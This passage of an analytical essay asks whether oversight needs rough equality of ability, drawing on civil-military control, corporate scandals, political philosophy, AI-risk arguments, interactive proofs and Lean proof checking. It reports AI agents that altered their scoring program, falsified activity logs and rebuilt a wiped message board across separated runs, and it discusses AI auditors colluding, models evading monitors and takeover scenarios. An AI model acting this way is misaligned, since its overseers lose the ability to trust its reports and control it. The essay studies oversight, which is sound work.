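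That leaves the soldiers' own norms, which count as disposition. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that civilians keep control best by giving professional officers autonomy in military matters in return for their staying out of politics. Feaver replies that, by many of Huntington's own indicators, American civilians did not do this during the Cold War. This counts against Huntington's prescription but not against norms in general. *Principled Agents* (2017) adds the culture of each armed service to the agency theory Feaver uses. Feaver and Kohn (2021), in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, observe that senior officers support civilian control in principle but have thought little about how it works. Their support sounds more like habit than calculation, although people can respond to incentives without thinking about them.

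None of this work measures how much each factor contributes. Outside checks probably have a large effect on how faithfully officers carry out policies they dislike. The absence of coups seems to depend more on norms and on each soldier's expectation that the others will obey. Even a cynical officer will obey if he expects no one to join him in a revolt. Civilian control is therefore a poor example of outside checks restraining a stronger party that is hostile as a whole.

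A developer can avoid Truman's dependence on the army by having people control shutdown, using equipment that the model can't influence. If the developer instead uses copies of the model to monitor and restrain each other, it depends on the copies as Truman depended on the army, because the safeguard works only if enough copies are willing to enforce it.

### Four kinds of gap

Different kinds of capability gap need different remedies in these cases. Volkswagen, Boeing, Madoff and the German banks all knew more than their overseers, who could have narrowed the gap with evidence that the party being checked did not control. Road measurements did this for Volkswagen, and the Depository Trust Company's records could have done it for Madoff. Such evidence has to reach someone who will act on it, as the SEC's neglected letter about Madoff's empty account shows.

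More information helps less when a system acts faster than its overseers can. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to work out what was wrong. The same fault had occurred on the same aircraft the day before, but an extra pilot, who did not have to fly, recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would cut the power to the tail surface. That flight's captain did not record the use of the switches in the maintenance log, so the next day's crew knew nothing about it. People overseeing a fast system may need an automatic limit on it, or a way to stop it before they understand what is wrong.

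Soldiers' advantage over the civilians who oversee them is *force*. Better information does little to reduce it, because civilians may know all about a coup and still be unable to stop it. AI systems that don't control weapons or other essential equipment lack this advantage, so a developer or government can limit it by deciding what to connect them to.

None of the cases involves a gap in *general intelligence*, where the checked party is better than its overseers at nearly every kind of thinking. Every gap here is between humans, except in the case of MCAS, which was faster than the pilots but was a simple program with no goals of its own. Once Volkswagen admitted what its software did, the regulators easily understood it. The SEC's staff could have understood Madoff's fraud from a letter. A much more intelligent party might foresee the road test, forge the outside records, or do something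 that its overseers could not understand even with an explanation. We can't learn from the human cases how often these things would happen.

### Failures that nobody recorded

The cases are also a biased sample. Failed checks lead to inquiries and newspaper articles, but nobody writes a report when a regulator successfully checks a better-informed company. If 990 out of 1,000 such checks worked, someone who read only about the ten failures might conclude that checks never work when the overseer knows less. The House committee called the two crashes extraordinary, given how much safer flying had become over the previous two decades.

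The record also leaves out failures that nobody has discovered. Volkswagen might have kept cheating on emissions tests for years if a small research group had not paid for road tests, and Madoff was caught only because he confessed. So the true failure rate could be lower or higher than the famous cases suggest.

These cases also cannot show by themselves that the gap in knowledge caused the failures. At Minot, four groups missed six nuclear weapons that they were capable of recognising. To show that the gap was the cause, we would need to compare checks that differ in how much the overseer knows but are otherwise similar. The bank study comes closer to this than the scandals do, because it covers all 45 German banks that used their own models, whether or not they got into trouble, and compares estimates for the same borrowers. But those estimates differed in the banks' incentive to report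 a low risk, not in how much the supervisors knew. The result is therefore good evidence that companies use an advantage in knowledge when it pays them to, and weaker evidence about how large the advantage must be before a check stops working.

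## Theories about whether checks need rough equality

Some philosophers have argued that people can live under common rules only because they are roughly equal. If they are right, such rules might not bind an AI system far more powerful than any person. But the classical texts are about war, property and law, so whether their arguments also apply to audits depends on the details of each argument.

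### Hobbes, Hume and Hart on equality

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes accepted that some people are stronger or cleverer than others, but thought the differences too small to make anyone safe. He argued that the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining forces with others. Since nobody can rely on his own strength, everyone has a reason to give up some freedom if others do the same, and to accept a government that can punish people who break their word. Hobbes thought promises bind people only because they fear what will happen if they break them.

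Hobbes used equality to explain why people need a government. He didn't claim that they must be equal to it to check it, and he opposed dividing the sovereign's power, which Madison later recommended. His argument does suggest, however, that an AI nobody could defeat by stealth or by joining forces would have little reason to accept common rules or keep its promises.

Hobbes's case for equality of mind is weaker than his case for equality of strength. He excluded science from the comparison and treated most other good judgment as experience, which people gain equally in equal time. The assumption of equal time fails for a model that has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

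Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry* (1751), imagined rational creatures who live among us but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He concluded that we should treat them gently out of humanity but would owe them no justice. They would keep their possessions only with our permission, and our kindness would be "the only check" on us. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the passage controversial.

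If an AI system became powerful enough, people would be the weak creatures in Hume's story, and their safety would depend entirely on the system's disposition. But Hume's creatures are "incapable of all resistance", and people who can cut off a data centre's electricity can still resist. *Hume on Resentment* interprets Hume as requiring rough equality in the ability to make others feel one's resentment, which is different from equality of intelligence.

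Hume also gave real examples. He wrote that superiority over Native Americans tempted Europeans to imagine they were in this position, and that they then threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. So restraint can fail when the stronger party merely believes it has nothing to fear. Hume also wrote that women were commonly able to break up the alliance of men and gain a share of society's rights, although men had more force when united. This is an early version of an argument people now make about AI, that a weaker party can protect itself if the stronger one is divided.

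The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart came closest to a claim about enforcement. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he listed approximate equality among five plain facts about people that explain why legal systems share some content, such as limits on violence. *Opening Hart's Concept of Law* (1986) notes that he called this shared content a "natural necessity". The necessity depends on what people and the world happen to be like, so it could fail to hold for beings of another kind.

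Hart observed that nobody can dominate everyone else alone for long, since even the strongest person has to sleep. This rough equality gives everyone a reason to accept mutual restraint. It also makes punishment possible, because the people who support the law can overpower those who break it. If some people were vastly stronger than others, punishing them might be hopeless or too dangerous, and the weak could only submit on the best terms they could get.

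His real-world example was international law, which relies much less on organised force because states differ so much in strength. This is only partly discouraging, since states far stronger than the IAEA let its inspectors in even though it has no army, presumably because they care how other states would react if they refused.

All three philosophers were concerned with force rather than knowledge. Their arguments suggest that threats and promises would stop restraining AI systems if nobody could make those systems worse off. They don't show that a clever system would escape an audit if people could still make it worse off.

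### Rost on cognitive comparability

Rost's argument does concern knowledge. He thinks theories of governance assume a rough parity of minds, which he calls *cognitive comparability*. For example, the philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if citizens can follow and accept the reasons for it. Philip Pettit held that people are free only if they can effectively contest what those in power do. Both theories require that citizens be able to understand what their rulers are doing.

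Rost draws on these theories to build a test with six dimensions, and he treats each as a necessary condition. He applies it to an imagined superintelligent system with a limited public mandate that people can override and must periodically renew. He assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so the failures he finds don't depend on hostile goals.

| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's verdict on the imagined system |
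|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Its authority is rightful, and citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Fails, and fixing it needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Others can see what it does, make it explain itself and impose consequences | Fails with present technology |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what it does | Fails, and fixing it needs new political theory |
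| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | Fails, but better institutions might fix it |
| Institutional resilience | Its failure does not bring down everything else | Fails, but better institutions might fix it |

Rost divides accountability into transparency, answerability and sanctions. For a central bank, one of these can make up for weakness in another, but he expects all three to fail together with a superintelligent system. People might be unable to follow its reasoning even if they could see all of it, and legislators could not evaluate its testimony. They might also be unable to enforce a sanction.

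This argument is more convincing for transparency and answerability than for sanctions. Rost's reason is that all three depend on the overseer's ability to judge performance. But he also calls sanctions the most tractable of the three, and the weakness he identifies in them is that the system might evade them, which is a separate problem from whether the overseer can judge performance. A legislature that understood nothing the system said could still end the system's mandate by declining to renew it, though it might do so at the wrong time because it could not judge the system's work.

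Rost's definition of a "radical" gap also limits what he can conclude. Checks fail under such a gap by definition, just as a lethal dose kills by definition. But we can't learn from the definition of a lethal dose how many milligrams are lethal, or whether the heart and lungs fail at the same dose. Similarly, Rost can't show from his definition that several checks fail at the same gap, or that a particular AI system has passed that point. He gives reasons for expecting checks to fail together, but no measurements.

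He does answer a related objection, that a test based on democratic theory was certain to condemn rule by something cleverer than the citizens. He replies that the test gives varied results for existing institutions. Central banks do fairly well on accountability, while a secret algorithm that Wisconsin judges used in sentencing does badly on legitimacy. This reply is reasonable, but the gaps in ability are modest in all his examples, so they can't show where a gap becomes radical. To find out, someone would have to measure the gap independently, for example by comparing scores on the same tasks, and then record when each check fails.

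Rost's verdicts are also less damaging to AI safeguards than his conclusion may suggest. The two failures that he thinks need new theory concern the right to rule. Accountability and corrigibility are closer to what a safeguard does, and he leaves open whether technical progress could fix the failures there, although he warns that accountability may be harder to fix than this implies. If he is right, giving a superintelligent system public authority would be a mistake, but monitoring a coding agent could still be useful.

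One part of his argument does apply to ordinary safeguards. Overseers who can't follow a system's reasoning may judge it by its results instead, but then they need a good measure of those results. A much more capable system might understand better than they do how the measure can diverge from what they care about. The German banks exploited such a gap with a much smaller advantage.

### Why a large gap might defeat every outside check

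The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, argues that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would defeat any human check. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) starts from the claim that a system able to complete long and difficult projects must persist when it meets obstacles. If the system has unintended goals, a person who might shut it down or change those goals is another obstacle. The system would therefore behave well until people could no longer stop it, and its developers would learn almost nothing from its good record. MIRI compares testing such a system to watching someone play a board game to judge whether he would abuse power.

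MIRI imagines a superintelligence as at least the equal of a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people. Each week would give them about 200 years of thinking time. They could prepare many ways of taking control, and the overseers would have to block every one.

MIRI accepts that burying a system deep underground without a network connection could keep it harmless, but says it would then be useless. Few people doubt that a fully isolated system is safe or that an unrestricted one with bad goals is dangerous. The remaining disagreement is about whether some arrangement in between is both safe and useful, and the answer may differ from task to task.

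Whether checks need rough equality depends partly on how much room there is to outplay a person. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares a conflict with superhuman AI to playing a chess program that nobody can beat. But Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that some tasks leave little room for improvement above human level. A person who has learned noughts and crosses properly will never lose, however intelligent the opponent. A safeguard is more likely to hold against a more capable AI if getting past it is more like noughts and crosses than chess. The AI may still win by other means, such as persuading its human opponent to make a bad move.

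MIRI puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene aggressively. It supports this mainly with theory and analogies, which seem too uncertain to justify such a high number. It proposes a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, with an "off switch" for advanced AI projects. These are still checks, but people would apply them to other people before a gap opens between AI and human ability. OpenAI's proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability would be a milder way to keep that gap small.

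Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, turned the worry into a test for AI designs. He asks whether running the system would be disastrous if it suddenly knew everything and could bring about any outcome it chose. If so, he asks, why build something that would want to hurt you under those conditions? A design that depends on a monitor fails this test, because no monitor can stop an omnipotent system.

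In the earlier formula, this test sets the detection probability *d* to zero, which leaves a risk of *p* × *L*, the chance of a harmful act times the loss. It therefore tests only the system's disposition. It is a good test of the claim that safety can rest on safeguards alone, but it can't show that a safeguard is useless against a system of limited ability. Engineers still need to know what load a particular bridge can bear, even though any bridge would collapse under an infinite load.

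Many trusted people would probably fail the test too. Banks employ some cashiers who would steal if they were certain to get away with it, but who mostly don't. Developers could also keep the safeguards on a design that passes, in case they were wrong about its disposition.

A third way to make the point is an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which Holden Karnofsky retells in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. An eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, manage the money and make the decisions a parent would make. The child has no trusted adult to ask and cannot see CVs or check references, so must rely on an interview or a work trial. Some applicants want to help, and some only want to please the child for now. Others plan to take the money, and they know how a helpful applicant would behave.

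The analogy is good at showing why a much weaker judge may fail to identify a bad disposition. It is less useful for understanding checks, because it leaves out the ones that protect real heirs. An eight-year-old heir would have trustees, auditors and a court to supervise the chief executive. These checks don't require the child to match the executive's abilities, but they do require some other adult to nearly match them. Anyone who applies the analogy to superintelligent AI has to explain who would fill the role of those adults.

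Karnofsky adds that someone the child chooses may behave well at first and badly later. King Lear had to judge his daughters while he still held power, and their conduct then was a poor guide to how they would treat him once he gave it up. A model's good record under safeguards is likewise a poor guide to what it would do without them.

### Hanson on law

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about what AI systems would want. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he asks readers to imagine choosing a country to move to. Most would look for good work, low prices, people they liked and protection from theft and violence. They would care much less about how the inhabitants answered a survey on values.

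Hanson would choose future robots in much the same way. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, he mainly wants them to be productive and to settle disputes by law. Once they are vastly more capable, people would be like retirees living on their savings in a foreign country. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably if the robots kept the peace with them through the same law that robots used among themselves.

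In a follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he says that peace between large groups depends much more on making commitments and monitoring key acts than on empathy or similarity. He also suggests that people and robots live among each other, so that many alliances include both.

One difficulty with Hanson's plan is who would enforce the law. A retiree abroad relies on the local police. If the police are robots, people are safe only if those robots are willing to act against other robots on people's behalf. Once nobody can force the robots to obey the law, they will obey it only if they are disposed to, so the plan needs them to have at least one good value. A reader made a similar point under the original post, arguing that if we can build robots that value obeying the law, we could presumably give them other good values too.

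Hanson's best answer is that robots would need property law for their own purposes and would damage it by robbing people. This could well be true, but it depends on the amounts involved. Suppose everything people own would be worth $100 trillion to the robots, and trading with people is worth $5 trillion. Taking everything would then gain the robots $95 trillion more than trading. The law would protect people only if a conflict, plus the damage to the robots' trust in one another, cost more than that.

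A dominant group can apparently exclude others from the law's protection without losing that protection itself. European settlers in North America, for example, took land from Native Americans while maintaining a working system of property law among themselves.

MIRI makes a related objection to comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain by trading with someone weaker. MIRI argues that the principle stops protecting the weaker party when the stronger one would gain more by overpowering it. People stopped "trading" with horses after the car was invented. In his follow-up, Hanson concedes that most horses could not earn their keep. He might reply that people, unlike horses, can own shares in car companies, but those shares are worth something only while somebody enforces the owners' rights.

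*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects to Hanson on different grounds. Even if the law held, an AI system that wanted people to flourish could do far more for them than one that only traded with them. This is a good reason to want both law and shared values, but it doesn't show that the law would fail.

### Drexler on AI systems that check each other

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, would use AI systems to check other AI systems that are equally capable. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he proposes that some systems compete to draft plans while others look for faults in those plans. People would then choose a plan, with competing systems advising them. Drexler thus largely accepts that checks need rough equality, but the equality is between AI systems rather than between AI and people.

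The main objection is that the systems might collude against people. Drexler replies that collusion is hard when many systems have to take part and a single defector can ruin it. It is even harder when the systems have different histories and opposing objectives, can communicate only through limited channels, make one-off decisions and know little about each other's circumstances. He argues that developers have other practical reasons to build systems this way. For example, a critic with a different history is more likely to spot an error.

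Differences among auditors can make it much more likely that at least one reports a problem. Suppose ten AI auditors examine a deceptive plan, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 70%, the same as with one auditor.

Developers may find it hard to keep the systems apart. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the agents in the 2026 OpenAI incident communicated across runs that were supposed to stay separate. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents were using and wiped their message board, but the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. The incident shows that a developer may believe it has restricted communication when it hasn't, though it doesn't directly test Drexler's proposal, because these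 agents were not auditors covering up for a system they were supposed to check.

Incentives might help keep the auditors honest. Karnofsky describes AI systems whose training rewards them only for finding and fixing security flaws, and each system has to find flaws that the others missed. A system that kept quiet about a flaw to exploit it later would do badly in training. But training might produce systems that report flaws only when they expect a reward, so the incentives reduce the problem of the auditors' disposition but don't remove it.

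People also have to decide which system to believe. In Cotra's analogy, the child might ask one adult whether another is lying and then be unable to follow their argument. Karnofsky thinks it is uncertain whether the child could work out the truth. It would depend on whether the dispute came down to something simple enough for the child to verify. The theory of *interactive proofs* shows that a weak checker can sometimes verify the claims of a far stronger party.

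MIRI rejects using unaligned AI systems to solve alignment. Drexler's list of conditions is a serious answer to the idea that powerful systems would inevitably collude, but it doesn't show that the conditions would hold. People would need at least some capable systems to side with them, much as civilian governments need some of their soldiers to.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on withholding power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether greater intelligence brings control. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world. They point out that people became powerful mainly through technology rather than better brains, and that AI can add to people's power as earlier tools did. They also doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act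 against their own interests.

Their remedies come largely from ordinary engineering. A developer can give a system only the permissions it needs, monitor and audit what it does, and install automatic cut-offs. They expect organisations to give AI systems important responsibilities only after the systems have proved reliable in less important work.

This is a good answer to people who treat intelligence as force. Even a brilliant system can't empty a bank account itself if it can't make payments, although it may persuade someone else to do so or find a way to get permission. But this answer depends on people continuing to withhold power, and they may not. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organisations give control away to AI "one delegation at a time". They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved AI agents in use, while only a fifth had a procedure for retiring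 old agents. The survey was done for a company that sells control tools, and Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that its figures are rough.

Even careful organisations may gradually hand over too much power to AI. Rost describes how legislatures might see a system do well in one area and reasonably give it another. In a crisis, the system might exceed its mandate and receive approval afterwards because the results were good. Each decision could be sensible by itself, yet together they could leave people with few ways to take the power back.

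Giving an AI system more power because it performed well in minor tasks also raises Karnofsky's King Lear problem. Its record is good evidence about ordinary errors, which should appear in minor work too, but much weaker evidence about whether it would misbehave once it had enough power to succeed.

The agents in the OpenAI incident got past several ordinary controls. But Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that people had neglected basic security, so the incident doesn't show that normal engineering fails.

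### The comparison with corporations

Grace observes that much of the standard argument for AI catastrophe would apply equally well to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from most people's, seek power and can do things far beyond any individual's ability. Yet people have kept them more or less under control. If the argument wrongly implies that corporations will take over the world, either it is unsound or it needs a premise about how AI is different.

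She suggests that corporations may differ from AI systems because they consist of people, who can restrain them to some extent, and because they may not be intelligent or coherent enough to take over. The first difference seems more important, since a company planning a serious crime needs employees to carry it out, and any of them might refuse or go to the police. Boeing's authorized representatives show that employees often keep quiet, but a company can't count on all of them doing so. An AI system that can do the work with copies of itself doesn't face this risk unless some of the copies are inclined to object.

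The governments that check corporations are also large organisations, with their own specialists, courts and police. The record of corporations therefore mostly shows that one organisation can check another. It is weaker evidence that a person, or even a government, could check a system superior at nearly everything.

Grace also gives evidence that intelligence alone does not bring power. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average IQ, and elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. To show that people differ enough for comparisons between them to be informative, she points to chess, where the best and worst players are about 2,000 Elo points apart. The gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points.

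This makes it doubtful that a slightly more intelligent system would automatically take control, but it is less relevant to MIRI's scenario. MIRI expects superintelligence to win through better technology, as a modern army would defeat one from the 11th century, not by earning more or winning elections. Individual salaries are poor evidence about whether it would win that way. Grace still concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

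### Where checks built for people break for AI

The capability gap is only one of several reasons human checks might not work for AI, though most of these arguments treat it as the reason. Rosenbacke and colleagues say their examples break down over speed, borders, irreversibility and a checked system's ability to read the check and plan around it. Only the last depends directly on how capable the system is.

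Speed defeats peer review, for instance, because a reviewer may need weeks to assess what an AI system produces in minutes. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They want to expose the danger of *review debt*, which builds up when a company starts on the next system before it has dealt with important questions about the last one. They don't claim that checking must be faster than building, or that either number measures safety.

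Some checks can work on fast-moving activity even if the overseer understands very little about it. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move by an amount fixed in advance, so nobody has to explain a crash before trading stops. Ports once made ships wait outside the harbour for forty days because nobody could tell which ones carried disease, and this quarantine worked against some diseases centuries before anyone knew about germs. Both checks also stop harmless trades and healthy ships, and similar delays would be a serious drawback for AI systems whose main advantage is speed.

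A bank supervisor has no authority over banks in other countries, and AI developers can similarly move work out of a regulator's jurisdiction. This would be a problem even if AI systems were less capable than people, and the remedy is agreement between governments rather than a smarter overseer.

*Irreversibility* rules out a product recall. A carmaker can recall cars with faulty brakes, but a company that has published a model's weights can't recall every copy. Overseers therefore have to act before the release, when they know less about how people will use the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also treat letting a system act faster than people can respond as irreversible, and would either forbid it or require two people to approve it.

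*A system that can read the check* can find ways around it, and this problem grows most directly with the capability gap. During the OpenAI incident, agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that the system watching an agent write the record, never the agent itself. People also find ways around checks, as Volkswagen did when it designed software around the emissions test, but a capable model may find weaknesses faster and in more places.

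Cryptographers hold that a system should remain secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. The emissions test did not meet this standard, because anyone who knew the procedure could cheat. Brazil's audit lottery came much closer, because mayors knew how it worked but could not tell whether their town would be next. A developer can likewise choose at random which of a model's actions to audit, and keep the passwords where the model can't reach them. However capable the model is, it can't learn from the rules which actions the auditors will examine. To be sure of escaping detection, it would have to predict or influence the draw, steal the result, or do harm that the auditors would not recognise even if they looked.

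## Proofs and experiments with weak checkers and stronger AI

Computer scientists have shown that a weak checker can use random choices, much like Brazil's audit lottery, to test the claims of a party with unlimited intelligence. Their results are the clearest evidence that a check can work even when the checker is less capable than the party being checked, but they apply only to questions that someone can state exactly.

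### Interactive proofs

In an *interactive proof*, a *prover* tries to convince a *verifier* that a statement is true. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier is honest but can do only a modest amount of computation. A sound procedure lets an honest prover convince the verifier of any true statement, but gives any prover only a very small chance of convincing it of a false one.

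The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if moving the dots, with their lines still attached, can turn one into the other. A square of four dots and a triangle with a fourth dot joined to one corner both have four dots and four lines, but no rearrangement turns one into the other. Large graphs are harder to compare by trial and error, because there are about 2.4 quintillion ways to match up the dots of two 20-dot graphs.

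Suppose the prover claims that graphs A and B are not isomorphic. The verifier can test the claim like this:

1. It secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. It copies the chosen graph and shuffles the dots.
3. It shows the prover the copy and asks which graph it came from.

If the claim is true, the copy matches only one of the graphs, and a powerful enough prover can always tell which. If the claim is false, shuffled copies of A and B are indistinguishable, so the copy contains no information about the coin. However capable the prover is, it can only guess, and it is right half the time. A cheating prover therefore has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing 20 rounds.

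The verifier only has to shuffle dots and keep the coin toss secret, and it never compares the graphs itself. A prover that could see the result of the toss would pass every round, so the guarantee depends on ordinary security as well as mathematics.

In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir, building on other researchers' work, proved which questions this method can settle. His theorem, IP = PSPACE, equates two sets of yes-or-no questions. IP contains the questions whose answers a verifier can check by interrogating a prover in a reasonable time. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. "Reasonable" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One such question is whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. So by questioning an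 unbeatable player, a poor Hex player could become practically certain that the other's claim about a position was true.

Shamir's method turns the question into a claim about a sum far too long for the verifier to add up. The prover supplies a short polynomial that supposedly summarises the sum. The verifier substitutes a random number and asks the prover to justify the result, which is a claim about a smaller sum. They repeat this until the verifier can do the remaining calculation alone. A prover who starts with a false claim has to keep defending false claims, unless the true and false polynomials agree at the random number. Two different polynomials of degree three agree at no more than three points. If the verifier picks from a billion numbers in each of 100 rounds, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 300 in a billion.

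This is a remarkable result, but it applies only to exactly defined questions. Most of what developers want to know about an AI system, such as whether a plan will harm anyone, is not exactly defined. The theorem also covers only the truth of an AI's answers, not its other behaviour, so an AI could answer every question about Hex correctly while stealing a password.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the idea to a person who questions a model before deciding whether to accept its answer. The model's answers can influence what the person asks next, so a limit on the chance of being misled has to hold after every possible conversation. The paper offers a way to achieve this. The graph test doesn't have this problem because no answer can affect the next coin toss.

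### Proof checkers and the mathematics of 2026

Mathematicians have a more practical way to verify work they could not have produced. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to check the answer. A *proof checker* is a program that does something similar for whole theorems. The author writes the proof in a formal language, in enough detail that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic, and the program checks each step.

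Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe its design as a small trusted program, the *kernel*, that checks untrusted proofs. As long as the kernel works properly, users don't need to know who wrote a proof or whether the author was honest. In inspection game terms, the kernel detects an invalid step with probability close to one, however clever the author is.

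Until recently, writing such proofs was slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take about five months.

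The largest release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports. (Xena is a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.)

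A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code, which fits the view that proof checking prevents such errors. But this is weak evidence, because more than half of the manuscripts had no code, and three picked at random would have about a 17% chance of all lacking it. The three also shared an error, so they are closer to one case than to three. The way the kernel works is a better reason to trust a checked proof than these withdrawals are.

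### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would therefore reject any proof of it. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof and the user would believe that a harder theorem had been proved.

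Readers of the OpenAI manuscripts could easily be misled in a similar way if they assume that Lean has checked the main theorem of every paper that comes with Lean code. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena found about 38, or one in eight, for which the code does not state the paper's main result. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more than that.

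Checking the statement can be laborious. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Xena estimates that around 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's statement means, and reports no known case of anyone claiming to have checked all the important ones carefully. That is far fewer than the 250,000 lines behind the statement's file. The proof checker reduces how much people must understand, but they still need expertise to check the definitions.

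Running the checker can also take more computing power than an overseer has. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores. He could then compile the proof, but it is slightly awkward for an overseer to depend on equipment from the party being checked. A university or a rival company could avoid this problem by running the same files on its own computers.

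A checked theorem may also come with a written argument that the checker has never examined. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. If they are right, the theorem Lean checked still holds, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the written argument elsewhere can't rely on Lean's check, which covered a different argument. They also show that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text, though experts may still translate a particular theorem correctly.

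Finally, the kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1. Lean accepted the false proof because of a bug in its kernel. A separate checker, Nanoda, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, but the version that accepted the proof predated that fix. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues produced a fix for Lean's bug within an hour of the report.

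The false proof exploited both bugs together. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the public report of Nanoda's bug. Two unrelated faults would rarely coincide by accident, but someone looking for a way past the checks can combine them deliberately.

Experts drew different lessons from the episode. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had helped find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that Nanoda caught all of them. Those mistakes were found through a deliberate search rather than in false proofs already in circulation, but they suggest that a second checker adds protection.

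By October, Lean came with four additional checkers. As de Moura recounts in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, so people can use con-leche to check AI proofs without relying on Claude's own claim that it is consistent. Bugs might remain in the compiler, which turns con-leche into something a computer can run, so the developers also produced a version in another programming language, which uses a different compiler.

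Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it appeared in November. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless someone asked it to. In 2026, more capable AI made the checkers easier to attack but also easier to repair. For this kind of check, the overseers seem to have kept up.

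### Oversight games with a measured gap

Most work that companies give to AI has no formal statement to prove. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one on such tasks. *Scalable oversight* usually refers to methods that let a weaker party supervise a stronger one.

They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer's expected chance of winning is

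1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer wins half the time against an equal opponent, about 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, about 9% when it is 400 points behind, and about 1% when it is 800 points behind.

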